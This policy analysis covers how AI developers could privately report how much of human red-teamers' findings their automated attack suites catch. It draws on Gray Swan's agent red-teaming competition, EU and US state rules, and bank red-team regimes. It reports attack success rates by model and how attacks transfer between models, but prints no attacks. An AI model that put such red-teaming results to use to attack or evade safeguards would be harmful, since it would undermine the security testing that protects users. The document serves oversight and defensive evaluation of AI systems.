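A developer that doesn't want to publish its recall figure could show it to a government body in confidence. The obvious candidates are two safety institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST). Both test models by agreement with the developers, whereas a law can oblige a developer to give information to regulators and auditors.

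A developer may already have given one of the institutes such a comparison, but none appears to have said so publicly, and outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing.

### How confidential reporting could work

The developer in the invented campaign could ask an institute to check its 26 matches without handing over any attacks. The developer would send short descriptions of all 100 listed findings, 40 from people and 60 from the suite, in random order. Two reviewers at the institute would group the descriptions that seem to refer to the same weakness. The developer would reveal which ones came from people only after the reviewers had finished.

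If a description was too vague to judge, the reviewers could read the full record at the developer's office without taking a copy. The institute would keep the counts and descriptions, and the attacks would stay with the developer. Anyone who stole the institute's files could still learn which kinds of attack the suite had missed, so the institute might keep only the counts for biological findings.

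The institute could then give the developer its verified figure, confirm to the public that the comparison took place, and publish a combined figure for several developers. A private auditor could check the matches just as well, but the developer would probably be paying the auditor.

### What Gray Swan's competition shared, and with whom

The closest case is Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, whose scenarios OpenAI reused to test GPT-Red. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the method of analysis. Five employees of the two institutes co-wrote the paper with staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

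Dziemian and colleagues describe several levels of access to the results.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the competition data |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| Anyone who asks | How a model performs on the full benchmark |
| The public | A success rate for every named model, the test environment, and 95 attacks on Qwen |

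The 95 public attacks worked on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. Researchers can therefore study real attacks that are of little use against the leading commercial products.

The public results also rank the models by name. People succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's and Meta's models were among those in between. Employees of three developers therefore co-authored a paper with unflattering results for some of their own companies' models. This wasn't a very hard test of their openness, since Anthropic had the best result and Google, which had no employee among the authors, had the worst.

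Apart from Gray Swan, only the two institutes can compare attacks on different companies' closed models. CAISI reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. A developer with a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on a rival's stronger one, but it doesn't receive those attacks under the sharing rules. An institute could warn the developer without naming the rival.

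The competition data give the institutes human red-teaming results for 13 models, but no results from the developers' own automated suites. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements, and it doesn't mention collecting automated results for comparison. OpenAI could supply the automated results for GPT-5.1 by giving the institutes GPT-Red's attacks on the same scenarios.

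Both institutes seem capable of this work. According to OpenAI, CAISI combined cybersecurity and machine learning methods to find vulnerabilities in the company's AI agents, and the UK institute red-teamed the company's safeguards against biological misuse. In April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) announced that CAISI's predecessor would join the UK institute in judging an earlier competition. But OpenAI and the institutes worked together by agreement, and either side could decline to do more.

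### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission describes them as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives them a way to show that they are meeting those duties. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the duties in the act.

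A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that the report covers the systemic risks the developer identified, how it analyzed them and what it did to reduce them. Signatories also have to report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The public gets only summaries of the safety framework and model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove sensitive details from these summaries.

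The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a secondary source, a developer can skip them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a process in which developers identify risks, partly by consulting experts, and then analyse them through rigorous evaluation. Human and automated red teaming could both contribute to this process, but the code does not appear to require anyone to compare the findings of the two methods.

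### What three US states require

Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and it goes further by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110–0, and the history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments to the Senate's text.

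The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. That definition excludes a chatbot giving one patient dangerous advice about medicines, and it would probably exclude most of the 40 human findings in the invented campaign.

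The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to write a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may ban copying and require the auditor to read it on site. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result.

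The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer decides for itself which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It then sends the state the same redacted copy, so Illinois officials will usually start with the same version of the audit as everyone else. The state also receives, in confidence, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regular summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The act exempts both from freedom-of-information requests.

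The act's rules on publication, reporting and auditing don't require a comparison of human and automated testing. But a developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the auditor checks whether it did. If a developer promised in its framework to measure recall before every major release, the auditor would have to check that it had, so a cautious developer might leave the promise out.

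The act also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that praised its automated tests after privately measuring low recall might not qualify for that exception.

The California and New York laws are mostly similar to the Illinois act, apart from the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois act largely follows them, and that its duties include published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither appears to require a developer to match its human and automated findings.

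The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor appointed under the accord could ask for a recall figure, but the reported terms don't mention one.

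| Measure | What the developer publishes | What it reports to government | When it applies | Does it require a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for those who sign | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Model report and serious incidents | Model report due before market release | Apparently not |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 | Apparently not |
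| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents | From January 2027 | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency reports and redacted audit | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risks | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | No |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Signed September 2026 | Not in the reported terms |

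### How bank regulators handle red-team results

For more than a decade, financial regulators have collected red-team results that nobody wants to publish in full. Under CBEST, a programme that began in 2014, British regulators ask important banks and other financial firms to let outside testers attack their live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* requires the firm to hire two accredited companies, one to work out who might attack it and how, and the other to carry out the attacks. Only a small group of senior people at the firm know about the test.

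The testers write a report, and the firm forwards it to the regulator. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, staff names, server names and other technical evidence are removed first, so even the regulator doesn't receive full instructions for an attack. The testers also score how well the firm detected and responded to them, and the firm can't vet that score before the regulator sees it. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and supervisors follow its progress, typically for six to 12 months or longer.

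The European equivalent, TIBER-EU, includes a step much like measuring recall. After at least 12 weeks of attacks, the testers list everything they did. The firm's defenders, who didn't know about the test, then record which of those steps they had noticed, and the two teams review the attack together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls both teams' reports highly sensitive and requires controls on who can read, keep and destroy them. Somebody with access to the reports could calculate the share of attack steps that the firm's monitoring caught. This share differs slightly from recall because the defenders are trying to notice an attack in progress, whereas an automated suite tries to find the weakness before anyone uses it.

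Managers and authorities also get a shorter summary, which the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes as sanitised. If the authority approves the summary and the repair plan, it issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. National authorities can send anonymised findings to a centre at the ECB that looks for common weaknesses.

In Britain, regulators publish a report on weaknesses common to several firms, without naming the firms. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that regulators had previously shared the results only with participating firms. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments. It describes unpatched systems, weak passwords, poorly tuned monitoring and help desks that don't check who is calling. It also counts 469 successful tactics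 across the tests, but doesn't say how many of the 13 assessments found each weakness.

Readers of a similar report on AI could learn that automated suites often miss weaknesses in long conversations. The report would be more useful if it included the numbers, such as 4 of 14. The regulators could presumably have given such numbers for banks too.

The effect of these reports on security is hard to judge. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* says the latest results suggest that basic gaps persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. The regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps". But 13 tests are too few to show a trend, especially if the regulators tested different firms the year before, and nobody knows how the firms would have done without the programme.

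Bank testing is also too slow to copy directly. Under TIBER-EU, 12 weeks of attacks are followed by at least 18 weeks of reports, joint exercises and planning if each stage takes its full time, for a total of at least 30 weeks. The ECB expects a firm to repeat the test only about every three years. An institute would have to finish the matching within weeks to tell a developer anything about its current model.

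### What a safety institute lacks

A bank can't easily refuse a test that its supervisor requests. The EU law DORA requires some financial firms to undergo this kind of testing, according to *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. A safety institute that depends on voluntary agreements can't require developers to take part. Those with poor figures are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the pooled figure too high. The institute should at least publish how many developers it invited and how many took part, since embedded evaluators have already accepted terms that let a company withdraw without readers knowing.

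Like private evaluators, an institute needs the developers' goodwill for its other work. Losing early access to a company's next model could harm public safety more than publishing one awkward figure would help it. Bank testers have a milder version of this problem because the bank pays them. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and supervisors now scrutinize firms that don't more closely. An institute could rotate the people who check the matches, but the developer would still be dealing with the same institute because each country has only one.

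The staff time needed to check results seems manageable. At the rate assumed earlier, checking the invented campaign takes 100 hours, so checking four campaigns a year from each of six developers would take 2,400 hours, or less than two full-time employees. But the people qualified to do it are probably the ones the institute wants for testing new models before launch.

Leaks are a more serious worry. An institute that stored full attacks from every major developer would be a better target for a spy than any single company. Gray Swan and two governments may already be in that position, because they have the full competition data. Checking recall requires much less data, so an institute could do it without creating another store of attacks.

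Developers might also fear government lawsuits. The Illinois attorney general will receive every developer's redacted audit report, and other states have already sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Giving results to an institute without enforcement powers is less risky, but a developer would want to know in advance whether the institute could pass them to a regulator. Illinois exempted auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests, which keeps them from the public but not from prosecutors.

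Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in banking because there are so few leading developers. Suppose three take part, each with 40 human findings, and their suites catch 26, 24 and 16 of those findings. The institute publishes the total, 66 of 120, or 55%. The first developer can subtract its own 26 and learn that the other two averaged 50%. If only the first two had taken part, each could work out the other's result exactly.

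Customers, by contrast, can't tell from a pooled figure of 55% which developer had 65% and which had 40%. The institute could issue an attestation for each company, as TIBER-EU authorities do, to confirm that it had checked a comparison of 40 human findings under agreed rules. That would be more trustworthy than the company's own statement in a system card, but readers still wouldn't know the result.

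### Comparing companies in private

Supporters of confidential reporting could reply that the figures can have an effect even if customers don't see them. The institute could tell each of the three developers its own recall and the range for the group, 40% to 65%. Executives at the company with 40% would know that they were last and that at least one competitor had done much better with the same kind of tool. They could improve the suite without exposing an attack or explaining the figure to investors.

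A fair comparison needs the same testers and matching rule for every company, and an institute could arrange this more easily than the developers could. It could also divide the testers' time evenly among the companies' models, which Gray Swan's competition did not do.

Even then, 40 human findings per company would be too few to rank suites with similar recall. The company with 65% might also relax after learning it ranked first, even though its suite had missed 14 of the 40 known weaknesses.

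There is little evidence on whether private comparison would change what developers do. In banking, much of the pressure on a firm comes from the supervisor who checks its repairs for months afterwards, and a safety institute has no such power over an AI company. At most, an institute could repeat the comparison with the next model and show the company whether its recall had improved. Engineers who want a better suite could take that result to their managers, but a company that disliked the result could stop taking part.
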